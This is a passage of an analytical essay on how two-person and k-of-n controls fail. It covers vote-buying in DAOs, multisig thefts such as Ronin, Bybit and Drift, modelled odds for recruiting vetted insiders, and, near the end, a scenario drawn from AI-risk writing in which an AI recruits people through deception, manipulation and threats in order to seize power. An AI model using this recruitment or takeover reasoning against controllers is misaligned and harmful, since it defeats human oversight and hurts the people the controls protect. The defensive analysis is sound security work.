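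None of these attackers had to corrupt a voter. Low turnout and thinly traded tokens made it cheap to become the majority, which has no direct equivalent in a bank or a missile silo. But the cases show that people will take control when it costs less than the value it protects. There is also some evidence that people consider whether a vote will be decisive. *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights* (Rossello, Balietti and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 230,000 DAO votes and found that this changes how much people will pay for voting power, although not always in the same direction.

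### Deposits, secrecy and vetoes

One defence is to make voters put down a deposit that they lose if they end up in the minority. Suppose the 101 voters in the shipment example each deposit $10,000 and lose all of it if they are on the losing side of a close vote. The attacker now has to promise each voter more than $10,100, and the most the attacker might have to pay rises from $5,050 to about $505,000. This keeps out attackers who can't raise that much. But a successful attack still costs the attacker nothing, and honest voters then lose their deposits, which puts more pressure on them to go along.

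Deposits also deter only acts that the rules punish. None of the three Ethereum contracts requires a validator to do anything that would forfeit the deposit. An employee's pension has the same weakness as a deterrent, because the employee may keep it after a careless approval, even if somebody paid for the carelessness.

Secret ballots make it harder to pay for decisive votes. If the developer can see only the result, the cheapest reliable offer is to pay two of the three neighbours $100,000 each when the sale goes through. Secrecy raises the cost from $3 to $200,000. But the Arbitrum election in April 2025 had a secret ballot, and the sale of votes still went ahead because the buyer trusted LobbyFi to vote as promised. A post republished by ChainCatcher warns that trusted hardware could let voters sell their votes even under the most advanced secret-voting systems.

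Under a 2-of-2 rule, keeping approvals secret hides nothing from the buyer, because the act can go ahead only if both controllers approve it. An employer might as well record who signed. Dal Bó finds that public votes are no cheaper to buy than secret ones when voters face strong enough personal consequences. A public record also shows the employer whom to replace.

Another defence in Dal Bó's draft lets any single member switch the rule to unanimity before the vote. The developer would then have to compensate all three neighbours in full. But one stubborn or bribed member could also block any proposal. That may be acceptable for launching a missile, where doing nothing is usually the safe choice, but not for an emergency repair.

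### Keyholders with names

Many of these attacks would be harder to use against a bank officer or a missile crew. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect profit-seeking validators to run software that watches for bribes and accepts any that pay enough. Human controllers have to decide for themselves whether to take a bribe, and their employer and the police can find them. Taking the money is a crime, so controllers have a lot to lose by signing, and the buyer has to offer enough to make up for it.

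Controllers also have loyalties to each other and to the people they protect. The blockchain models allow for some honest participants, but a buyer who needs only a majority of thousands of validators can ignore them. Under a 2-of-2 rule, the buyer can't ignore an honest controller because the buyer needs both.

A smart contract also cannot check most of what controllers do. It can verify a digital signature, but not that an officer turned a key underground or that a scientist carried a vial out of a laboratory. Someone would have to report the act to the contract, and the buyer and the controllers would both have to trust that person. They could instead ask a panel to vote on whether the act happened, but Buterin's attack was designed to corrupt panels whose members are paid for agreeing with the majority.

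Members of Arbitrum's Security Council, who hold keys to blockchain funds, go through identity checks, so they have reputations to lose and can face arrest. But they exercise their power by signing transactions, which a program can verify, so a buyer could guarantee them payment in a way that would be impossible with a missile crew.

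## How can one attack compromise several keyholders at once?

If one company manages several of the keys, or all the keyholders use one supplier's software, a thief who breaks into that company or supplier can get enough approvals without bribing or persuading any keyholder. Some of the largest cryptocurrency thefts since 2022 happened this way.

### What a k-of-n signature proves

Anyone who has a blockchain account's private key can sign payments from it. An owner who doesn't want to trust one person with the key has two main options. One is a multi-signature wallet, in which each of n people has a separate key and a smart contract releases money once it receives k valid signatures. The other is threshold signing, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify in *RFC 9591*. Each person holds a share of a single key, and any k of them can produce a joint signature without assembling the key,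 whereas Shamir's method requires them to rebuild the secret before they can use it.

A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but not that the rightful keyholder used it or knew what the transaction would do.

### Keys used without their holders

Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held their deposits on Ethereum and released them when five of nine validators signed. On 23 March 2022, thieves used five validators' keys to withdraw currency worth more than $620 million, according to FXStreet's *Battle-hardened Ronin bridge to Axie reopens following $600M hack* (2022).

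Sky Mavis ran four of the Ronin network's nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that the attackers tricked one employee, used that person's access to get into the company's systems, and reached all four validators from there. A separate organization, Axie DAO, ran a fifth. In November 2021 it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the attackers could also get the fifth signature they needed from inside Sky Mavis.

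The small number of validators, which Ronin blamed in its *Community Alert* (2022), would have mattered less if the attackers had needed to break into five organizations. Withdrawing the old permission would have left them one signature short.

Chainflip, a service for swapping currencies between blockchains, had many more keyholders. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that its vaults required 100 of 150 validators and that it replaced the keys every three days. In an earlier description of its security, Chainflip contrasted this design with Ronin's. It argued that an attacker would have to corrupt a large share of the validators, each of whom would risk losing a deposit.

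On 21 November 2026, a thief took about $12.6 million from Chainflip, nearly everything in its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. According to the preliminary account in Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), the thief exploited a flaw in an outside networking library that the validators' program used, and copied key shares from their machines. The investigation has not yet confirmed every step. If the account is right, the deposits gave no protection because the validators' operators hadn't chosen to do anything wrong.

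The size of the group gave little protection either. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a usable flaw in software that all 150 validators run, the chance that an attacker compromises at least 100 of them is also about one in a thousand. It would be about one in 10⁶² if each validator instead had an independent 10% chance of being compromised.

### Holders who signed without knowing

In February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when another exchange, Binance, lost about $6.3 billion. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), the Binance money left through wallets that pay out without human approval, so that theft is not a test of k-of-n rules.

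Bybit's wallet required three signatures. The signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers compromised the computer of one Safe developer and altered the page, which kept working normally for other customers. Bybit's signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but they signed an instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

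Two forensic firms that investigated the theft found no sign of a break-in at Bybit, according to Bybit (2025). On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had reported that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. That would be a natural explanation if the attackers had to obtain each signature separately.

The signers had another chance to catch the false transaction on their hardware wallets. These small devices store keys and have their own screens, which don't depend on the web page. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on those screens. But Rivas and colleagues point out that the important details were not easy to read, and that Bybit had approved a similar-looking transaction for legitimate reasons a month earlier. Three careful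 signers could therefore have missed the problem for the same reason.

The best-documented case of 2026 began with face-to-face deception. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had a five-person Security Council, and any two members could approve a change. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), an account by the law firm Crowell & Moring, people posing as a trading firm began meeting Drift's staff in autumn 2025. They went to industry conferences, joined working sessions, helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million on the platform. Eventually the attackers got two council members to sign transactions in advance, and neither member realized that these would hand over control of the platform.

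The attackers used the signatures on 1 April 2026 and took about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist*. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) puts the loss at $295 million and reports that the forensic firm Mandiant linked the attack to North Korea. The people at the conferences did not appear to be North Korean. Crowell & Moring note that such operations often use intermediaries with invented careers that can pass a background check.

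Drift's attackers had to deceive two people, so the second signature added some protection. But they could use the same false firm and months of preparation for both, so deceiving the second signer probably took much less work than deceiving the first.

### Counting points of failure

The number of signatures was a poor guide to how much the attackers had to do:

| Theft | Signatures needed | What the attackers had to defeat | Loss |
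|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company's systems | Over $620 million |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 | One supplier's systems | Over $1.4 billion |
| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 | Two people, with one cover story | $285–295 million |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 | One flaw in shared software | $12.6 million |

The table includes only successful thefts, and thieves look for weak targets, so it doesn't show that most k-of-n rules are this weak. It does suggest a better measure, the effective number of controllers, which is the smallest number of separate things an attacker must defeat to get a quorum.

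To find the effective number of keyholders, an organization lists the keyholders and everything that more than one of them relies on, such as an employer's network, a supplier or a shared screen. It then works out how many approvals an attacker would gain by compromising each item on the list. The effective number is the smallest number of items that would together give the attacker a quorum. If one administrator can reset the passwords of both the maker and the checker at a bank, the effective number is one, however careful the checker is.

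At Ronin, defeating Sky Mavis gave the attackers five signatures, or four without the old permission. If the other validators had nothing in common with each other, the effective number would have been:

| | 5-of-9 rule | 8-of-9 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old permission still active | 1 | 4 |
| Old permission withdrawn | 2 | 5 |

The count is an upper limit, because a link missing from the list can only lower it. Someone who checked Ronin's arrangements in January 2022 might have learned that the signing agreement was over and counted two, when the correct count was one. Few people could have known about the flaw that Chainflip's thief used.

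The effective number also doesn't reflect how hard each item is to defeat or how many items the attacker can choose from. Suppose compromising any one of six suppliers would give an attacker the whole quorum, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The effective number is one, as it would be with a single such supplier, but the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is almost 6% instead of 1%.

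### Comparison with voting-bloc entropy

People who study DAOs have a similar problem, because one person with 51% of the tokens can spread them over many accounts and make ownership look widely shared. Austgen and colleagues, who built the Dark DAO prototype, proposed a measure called voting-bloc entropy. It groups together voters who prefer the same outcome in every vote under study, and puts those who barely care about any outcome in a group of their own. It then measures how evenly votes are spread across the groups. In the version they use for their proofs, only the largest group matters:

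entropy = −log₂(largest group's share of the votes).

If nine voters with one vote each are each in a separate group, the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.2. If five of them belong to one group, it falls to 0.85, and if all nine do, it falls to zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equal-sized groups, which is 9, 1.8 and 1 in these cases.

Grouping Ronin's nine validators by who could sign for them would have given an effective count of 1.8, which is a useful warning. But that count is the same for a quorum of five or eight, even though the attackers would have had to compromise only one party to reach five signatures and four parties to reach eight.

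Shared interests are a poor guide to shared weaknesses. If entropy is measured by grouping keyholders according to their interests, two bank officers who both want to protect the bank form a single group with zero entropy, even though the bank needs them to share that goal. Two validators with opposite interests can still be compromised by one attack if they run the same faulty library.

Austgen and colleagues allow other ways of grouping voters, so an analyst could group them by supplier or employer. But their definition puts each voter in exactly one group, and dependencies overlap. Suppose Ana and Ben share an employer, while Ben and Carla share a supplier. Grouping by employer misses the link between Ben and Carla. Putting all three in one group wrongly implies that a single failure would reach both Ana and Carla.

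The entropy is also hard to measure. Austgen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe voters' interests directly, though past votes give some indication. An employer can at least ask who can reset a controller's password.

### Separating devices, checks and organizations

Most proposed remedies try to remove shared points of failure. After the theft, Drift announced that its signers would come from several organizations, use devices reserved for signing, and verify each transaction outside the main signing page. The evidence for such measures comes mostly from reconstructing past attacks and asking what would have stopped them. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of losses at organizations with and without the measures.

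A dedicated device protects a signer from malicious software on an ordinary work computer, but it would not have been enough at Bybit if the signers had still relied on Safe's page to check what they were signing. Separate devices can also share a supplier. White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* on an October 2026 case in which thieves stole $86–93 million from users of more than 300 hardware wallets. The manufacturer said the devices appeared to have come from one reseller, and researchers who opened some of them found added parts that sent the owners' secrets to the thieves. An organization that buys all its signers' devices from one shop takes the same risk, but using several makers requires more training and support.

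Separate verification deals more directly with the failure at Bybit. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can make only the payments the company needs, so that a device's screen can show them in plain language. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. The company would have to maintain both and would lose some flexibility. If the service can only block transactions, an attacker who compromises it still needs the signatures. However, a fault in the service could delay legitimate payments.

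Safe now checks that the signature matches the proposed transaction, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the service rejects proposals that fail this check. This blocks one attack, but attackers who control a page can still change what people see on it. A readable screen also does not protect a signer who trusts the person asking and accepts an innocent explanation for an unusual request.

Spreading the keys across organizations would have made Ronin's theft much harder. After the attack, Sky Mavis planned to expand from nine validators to 21, and eventually to more than 100. But this approach is limited when everyone runs the same software, as Chainflip's 150 validators do. The organizations could commission separate programs, but that would be much more expensive, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can still share faults.

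Raising the quorum is easier but makes the system less reliable. Sky Mavis originally chose five of nine because some validators kept falling behind the network. If each validator is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, a 5-of-9 bridge would be down about 0.003% of the time. Under the 8-of-9 rule that Ronin adopted after the theft, it would be down about 7% of the time.

Frequent key replacement limits how long a stolen key is useful, but Chainflip's three-day cycle was too slow to stop the thief, who had registered as a new validator less than 20 hours before taking the first bitcoins. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* describes how the thief took another 10.5 bitcoins with the old key even after Chainflip had replaced its keys and paused the network.

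Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution. Drift had no such delay, and even a day would have given its staff a chance to cancel the change of control. A delay is less suitable for urgent repairs or for a service whose customers expect to be paid within minutes.

A delay also works only if someone is watching. At Ronin, a 72-hour delay with no alert would have run out three days before anyone noticed the theft. Chainflip's monitoring system posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft, but the system wasn't connected to the one that alerts staff because it was still on trial and had raised false alarms before. The thief emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after the warning, and another half hour passed before a team member raised the alarm.

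Ronin's bridge reopened in June 2022 with daily withdrawal limits and a circuit breaker, which automatically halts suspicious withdrawals. A limit built into the bridge can cap the loss even if an attacker obtains every signature, as long as the attacker can't use those signatures to change the limit.

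## What limits the recruitment of several vetted insiders?

When two controllers share no supplier, employer or screen, an attacker usually has to recruit each one separately. Intelligence services have long experience recruiting people who have passed security checks, and some of their methods and failures are public.

### From first contact to pitch

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, divides recruitment into six steps. A recruiter spots someone who could supply what the service needs, assesses that person's access and motives, develops a relationship, and then asks the person to spy. If the person agrees, the service trains and directs the new agent, and eventually hands the agent to another officer or ends the relationship.

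The pitch is the moment when a recruiter asks the target to cooperate. Until then, the recruiter's dinners and favours could pass for ordinary friendship or business. The pitch reveals what the recruiter wants, and an honest target can report it. Pitch risk is the probability that the target does so and exposes the attempt. During the Second World War, the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, told its officers to test a target's reactions before asking openly and to keep a way out in case the target refused.

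CIA officers traditionally used the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego, to explain why people agree to spy. Burkett thinks this puts too much weight on people's weaknesses and prefers RASCLS, a list of six influences from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. For example, someone who has accepted favours may feel obliged to return them, and someone who has agreed to a small request may find it harder to refuse a bigger one.

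If Burkett is right, a controller's reservation price isn't fixed, and a patient recruiter can lower it. The article supports this with Cialdini's general research on persuasion and with famous spy cases. Neither shows how much the approach improves a recruiter's chances with a vetted person. Burkett also warns that people who spy under coercion tend to be resentful, do as little as they can and may turn on the recruiter. These problems are worse for a plan that needs two coerced insiders.

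On either account, a recruiter has to build a separate relationship with each target, which can take months or years. The recruiter's time therefore limits how many controllers a service can try to recruit, although a machine that could persuade many people at once might not have this limit.

### Pitching two people

Suppose, as in the earlier bribery example, that each target has a 20% chance of accepting a pitch, so two who decide independently have a 4% chance of both accepting. Suppose also that each target has a 30% chance of reporting the pitch and a 50% chance of refusing without telling anyone. These figures are illustrative.

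Pitching the two controllers one at a time instead of both at once doesn't change the chance of success, but it lowers the risk of exposure. If the attacker pitches both at once, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If the attacker pitches the second controller only after the first has accepted, the chance is 30% + 20% × 30% = 36%.

| Controllers needed | All accept | Someone reports, if pitched at once | Someone reports, if pitched in turn |
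|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 4% | 51% | 36% |
| Three | 0.8% | 66% | 37% |

Adding a third controller hardly changes the risk of exposure in any one attempt, because an attacker who pitches to the controllers in turn rarely gets as far as the third. But the attacker also succeeds much less often, and can expect more than 46 exposures per success against groups of three, compared with nine against pairs and 1.5 against single controllers.

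These exposures matter most to an attacker who has to give up after the first report. If such an attacker moves from pair to pair, they succeed only 4 / (4 + 36) = 10% of the time.

Pitching both controllers at once saves time, which can also reduce risk. Suppose the attacker starts work on the second controller only after the first has accepted, and needs a year to reach the pitch. If the first recruit has a 5% chance each month of confessing or getting caught, the chance of lasting the year is 54%. The wait lowers the attacker's chance of success from 4% to 2.2% and raises the risk of exposure from 36% to 42%, still below the 51% for simultaneous pitches. An attacker with enough staff could instead get to know both controllers over the same months and pitch them a few days apart, so simultaneous pitches are worth the extra exposure only when those few days matter.

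### When any two will do

An attacker has more options if controllers are interchangeable, so that any two members of a group can approve the act. The attacker can try to recruit them one at a time, move on when someone refuses without reporting the attempt, and stop at the first report or when too few people remain. Or the attacker can try to recruit everyone at once, and the result depends on whether the employer can respond to a report before two controllers act.

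| Size of group | In turn: success | In turn: exposure | All at once: exposure | All at once: success if a report stops the act | All at once: success if the act comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 36% | 51% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 57% | 66% | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 76% | 83% | 7% | 26% |
| 10 | 16% | 84% | 97% | 2% | 62% |

The patient attacker is four times as likely to succeed with ten controllers as with two. Adding more controllers can't raise the chance much further, because in a large group somebody will probably report a pitch before two people have accepted.

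Acting quickly doesn't help an attacker against a fixed pair, because both must accept, and if they do, neither has reported the pitch. Speed matters a great deal when there are ten interchangeable controllers. Pitching all ten almost guarantees a report, but the attacker still succeeds 62% of the time if two recruits can act before anyone responds to it. An employer with many interchangeable controllers therefore has an extra reason to require a delay between approval and the act.

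### Knowing whom to ask

Suppose the attacker studies the ten controllers first and pitches only those who look promising. The attacker picks out 80% of those who would accept, 30% of those who would refuse silently and 10% of those who would report. If the attacker pitches these people one at a time, the chance of success is 42%, compared with 16% when pitching blindly, and the risk of exposure falls from 84% to about 20%.

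Against one particular pair, the same study doesn't raise the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker goes ahead only when both controllers look promising, the chance falls from 4% to 2.6%, because the study sometimes rules out people who would have accepted. But the risk of exposure falls from 36% to 1.5%, because the attacker leaves most pairs alone. An attacker who can choose among many sites can keep looking until a pair looks promising, and so has a 63% chance of succeeding before anyone reports a pitch, compared with 10% without the study.

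This attacker therefore gains more from assessing controllers well than from a larger group of them. This gives employers a reason to keep controllers' names, debts and grievances private, since an attacker can't study controllers without knowing who they are.

### Volunteers, friends and relatives

The real record of espionage differs from this model in an important way, because most known American spies didn't need a pitch. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed 209 people for a Defense Department research centre. How they started is known for 207 of them:

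| Began spying | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by a friend | Recruited by a relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 120 | 57 | 22 | 8 |

A foreign intelligence service recruited only 28% of them. Volunteers are attractive to a service because they take the risk of making the first contact. Many walked into or telephoned an embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches embassies.

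An attacker who wants to defeat a two-person control can't count on volunteers, because both controllers would have to volunteer. If one controller in 10,000 would ever volunteer, and controllers decide independently, both members would volunteer in only one pair in 100 million. The attacker might get one volunteer, but would then have to recruit that person's partner.

A volunteer might be able to recruit other insiders. Friends and relatives made 21% of the recruitments in Herbig's earliest period, 44% in the 1980s and 41% after that. About one spy in seven in the table was recruited by a friend or relative, though the table doesn't separate lone spies from groups.

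The best-known American example is the ring of John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He later recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend in the Navy, and then his own older brother and son. He also tried to recruit a daughter who was in the Army, but she refused and didn't report it for years. Walker's former wife also knew about the spying for many years before she told the FBI in 1984, which led to the arrests the next year.

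Clyde Conrad, a US Army sergeant, looked after war plans at a division headquarters in West Germany and sold them to Hungary. Zoltan Szabo, a former soldier, had recruited him. Conrad recruited Roderick Ramsay, a younger soldier in the same section, and Ramsay brought in others. The ring therefore included people who worked side by side, as the two members of a two-person control usually do.

In the model, a pitch from a friend could make the second controller much more likely to accept and less likely to report it. Suppose the attacker recruits one controller in the usual way, and that person then asks a partner who is also a close friend. If the friend would accept 40% of the time and report only 5% of the time, the chance of recruiting both doubles to 8%, and the risk of exposure falls from 36% to 31%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the attacker's pitch to the first controller.

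Neither ring shows that a foreign service can recruit two people it has chosen in advance. Walker and Conrad approached people they already trusted, and each member could steal documents without another member's help. Herbig's data also cover only people whose cases became public, so they leave out spies who were never caught and everyone who refused to be recruited.

Cash may be a poor measure of what it takes to recruit a controller. Of the Americans who began spying after 1990, 68% received no payment. Money was a motive for only 28%, and divided loyalties for 22%. Two colleagues may share a loyalty or a grievance, so an attacker could win over both with the same argument.

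### Conspiracies at guarded sites

Many people who protect nuclear material doubt that several insiders would ever act together. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold material usable in weapons. Most thought a single insider was a highly credible threat, but none thought a group of insiders was, and only a few considered a group even "somewhat credible".

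Bunn and Sagan consider this complacent. In one database of insider crimes that they cite, about 10% were conspiracies. That share is far higher than independence would produce, though it isn't the chance that any particular pair will conspire. Insiders rarely turn criminal, so two acting independently would almost never strike at the same place and time. Conspirators must usually recruit each other or respond to the same cause.

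The murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 is an example of a shared cause. That June, she had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence, but Gandhi refused because moving them would damage her reputation for treating all religions equally. In October two Sikh guards killed her. One was a long-serving favourite and the other had only recently joined. Extra guards had arrived after threats to Gandhi's life, but the officer in charge of her security had been preparing for an attack from outside.

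A cause like this makes the two controllers more likely to respond to a pitch in the same way. If the correlation between them is 0.25 for both accepting and reporting, the chance that both accept doubles from 4% to 8%. The risk of exposure from simultaneous pitches falls from 51% to 46%, because people who would report are more often paired with each other.

Bunn and Sagan also cite a 1998 conspiracy at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities, where insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's security service said it had stopped them. Bunn and Sagan's cases also include the Northern Bank robbery in Belfast, in which robbers coerced two officials into helping. Prosecutors later charged one of the officials with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

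Two cases that the guide chose to illustrate other lessons also turned out to be conspiracies, which the guide considers significant. This is weak evidence, because both were famous disasters, and conspiracies may produce more of those than lone insiders do. Even so, a site that has planned only for a lone insider has not tested whether it could stop two working together.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2020) recommends in its guide to insider threats that sites work through realistic scenarios, including collusion. It admits that collusion is hard to test because people with different access, authority and knowledge can combine in so many ways. A site with 200 insiders has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million possible groups of three. The IAEA suggests instead evaluating the measures that make collusion harder, such as surveillance and dividing up access and information.

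The IAEA also warns that the two-person rule stops working when partners become complacent, for example through a long friendship, and recommends rotating them where possible. If ten controllers were paired at random, two recruits would work together on only one shift in nine. An attacker who could wait would soon get a suitable shift, but each extra day gives a recruit more time to reconsider.

Rotation also helps an attacker by giving them ten people to try instead of two. Rotation works best if nobody knows the pairs in advance and controllers can't swap shifts. Suppose the attacker tries to recruit all ten on the same day and the act has to happen that day. With five fixed pairs on duty, the chance that both members of at least one pair accept is 18%, compared with a 62% chance of finding two willing people if any two of the ten could act together.

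### Offers to strangers

Some criminals offer insiders money without first building a relationship with them. In April 2024, current and former employees of T-Mobile, an American phone company, received text messages offering $300 for each SIM swap (Android Authority, *T-Mobile employees report being lured into scamming customers*, 2024). A SIM swap moves a customer's phone number to another device, so a criminal can receive the security codes that protect the customer's accounts.

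Verizon employees reported the same offer. Gatlan quotes a worker at the cable company Charter who, apparently like everyone else there, got a similar text offering $100 to reset an email account. The people who texted T-Mobile employees claimed to have used a staff directory. They assessed their targets so little that they also texted former employees.

Employees soon exposed the scheme by posting the messages on Reddit and sending tips to The Mobile Report, but exposure did the senders little harm. 9to5Mac notes that the texts came from many different numbers, which made them hard to block. The approaches continued. PhoneArena's *T-Mobile rep receives shocking request in a text message* describes a later case in which an employee turned down repeated requests for customers' information.

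A two-person control is much stronger against this kind of attacker. Suppose someone texts 10,000 employees and one in a thousand accepts. If each employee can do the job alone, the sender can expect ten accomplices. If each needs the approval of one fixed partner, the chance that both members of at least one of the 5,000 pairs accept is only about 0.5%. But if any two employees can approve the job together, the sender needs only two of the ten accomplices and can put them in touch.

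Criminals sometimes offer far more than $300. Tidy, a BBC cyber correspondent, describes one such offer in *'You'll never need to work again'* (2025). In July 2025 a stranger on the messaging app Signal offered him 15% of any ransom if he gave them access to his work computer, and later raised the offer to 25%. The stranger claimed to recruit for Medusa, a criminal group that breaks into organizations and demands money. To show that the gang would pay, the stranger offered a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000.

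Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along to see how such deals work. After three days he decided to ask the BBC's security team for advice the next morning. The gang lost patience first and flooded his phone with requests to approve a login. Tidy called the security team, which cut off all his access. The gang apologized and said the deal was still open, then deleted its account when he didn't answer for several days.

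The gang had apparently mistaken Tidy for someone with high-level access to the BBC's systems, but it lost only an account and a few days of messaging as a result. The recruiter also claimed that insiders had helped the gang break into two other organizations. That may be true, but the recruiter was trying to persuade Tidy and had an obvious reason to make it up.

Foreign intelligence services also contact strangers in large numbers, though usually under cover. In a statement published by the University of Portsmouth, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, spoke of more than 10,000 disguised approaches on professional networking sites. MI5 later said that fake recruiters working for the Chinese government had contacted more than 20,000 people in Britain on LinkedIn, according to a more recent article from the university. The two figures measure different things,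 so they don't show that the number of approaches doubled.

Hui's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025) reports that MI5 warned members of Parliament in November 2025 about similar outreach "at scale". The following June, the domestic security agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the FBI in issuing what they described as an unprecedented warning about Chinese military intelligence. Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026) reports that the targets included anyone with access to classified or privileged information.

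Most of these contacts are probably a low-effort way to spot and assess people, often through an offer of paid consulting, rather than pitches. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, describes one such offer to a reporter who had worked on its investigation of China. A supposed Singapore consultancy promised $300 for each analytical article, plus bonuses. Taking the money does not yet break any rule, and a target who ignores the message has little to report.

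### How often do targets report?

The model's 30% reporting rate is a guess, and there is little public evidence for a better figure. MI5's numbers cover people contacted, but not how many accepted or told their employer. The phone company employees who spoke out prove that some people report, but nobody outside the scheme knows how many texts went out or how many recipients replied. Tidy is one person, and had a professional reason to talk about the offer.

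There is more evidence on whether people report colleagues, and much of it is discouraging. Bunn and Sagan cite research suggesting that staff systematically underreport warning signs. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had already worried a supervisor or co-worker, but their organizations had ignored the signs. The study included only sabotage that went ahead, so it left out any that a timely report had prevented.

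Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. At work he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did.

Insiders may find it easier to report a recruitment pitch than to report a colleague, especially if the pitch comes from a stranger. They don't have to accuse a friend, and a prompt report protects them from suspicion. But an insider who has already accepted gifts or consulting fees has to admit to that, and may fear losing their clearance. The IAEA advises employers to let staff report suspicious behaviour without fear of punishment. This would help most if it also covered staff who had accepted such gifts or fees themselves.

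If 10% of targets would report a pitch, the attacker who moves blindly from pair to pair would succeed before the first exposure 25% of the time. That chance falls to 10% if 30% of targets would report, and to about 5% if 60% would.

An employer could estimate the rate by staging false pitches. People might behave differently if the offer were real, and staff might resent the tests. But a controller who knew about the tests would have another reason to report a genuine offer, since it might be one of them. The employer would also learn how long reports take to arrive. Tidy told an editor early on but didn't call the security team for more than three days, which would have been too late if the gang had needed only an afternoon.

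## Would an AI adversary be able to win over every controller?

The gang that approached Tidy presumably needed a person to write its messages. An AI system could hold a separate conversation with every controller at once, and some writers on AI risk think such a system could recruit enough people to overcome human opposition.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies would still need servers and property that people couldn't shut down. To get these, they could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats, or a genuine promise to treat their helpers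 well once AI is in charge. They might also use threats to win the cooperation of key people, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who use AI to seize power. It lists persuasion among the abilities that would help them. But it focuses mainly on the risk that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems, and would then not need to win anyone over.

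Neither argument is specifically about two-person controls. To defeat such a control by recruitment, an AI would have to find out what each controller would accept and tailor an offer to it. It would also have to reach enough controllers in time, convince them that it would keep its promises, and cope if one of them reported it. It might not need to do all of this every time. For example, an AI that needs any two of ten controllers within an hour can ignore a report that takes a day to reach anyone.

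### Changing minds

AI models are already better than skilled people at changing minds by text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and could win up to £1,000. After a conversation of about 14 minutes, the AI models moved people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters moved it by about 8.

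Coaching the debaters on the AI's methods didn't close the gap, but the gap disappeared when the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The models' advantage seems to come from fitting more factual claims into a conversation, and people were poor at noticing which were false. An AI might therefore lose much of its advantage in a phone call, where it can't deliver information much faster than a person.

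In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

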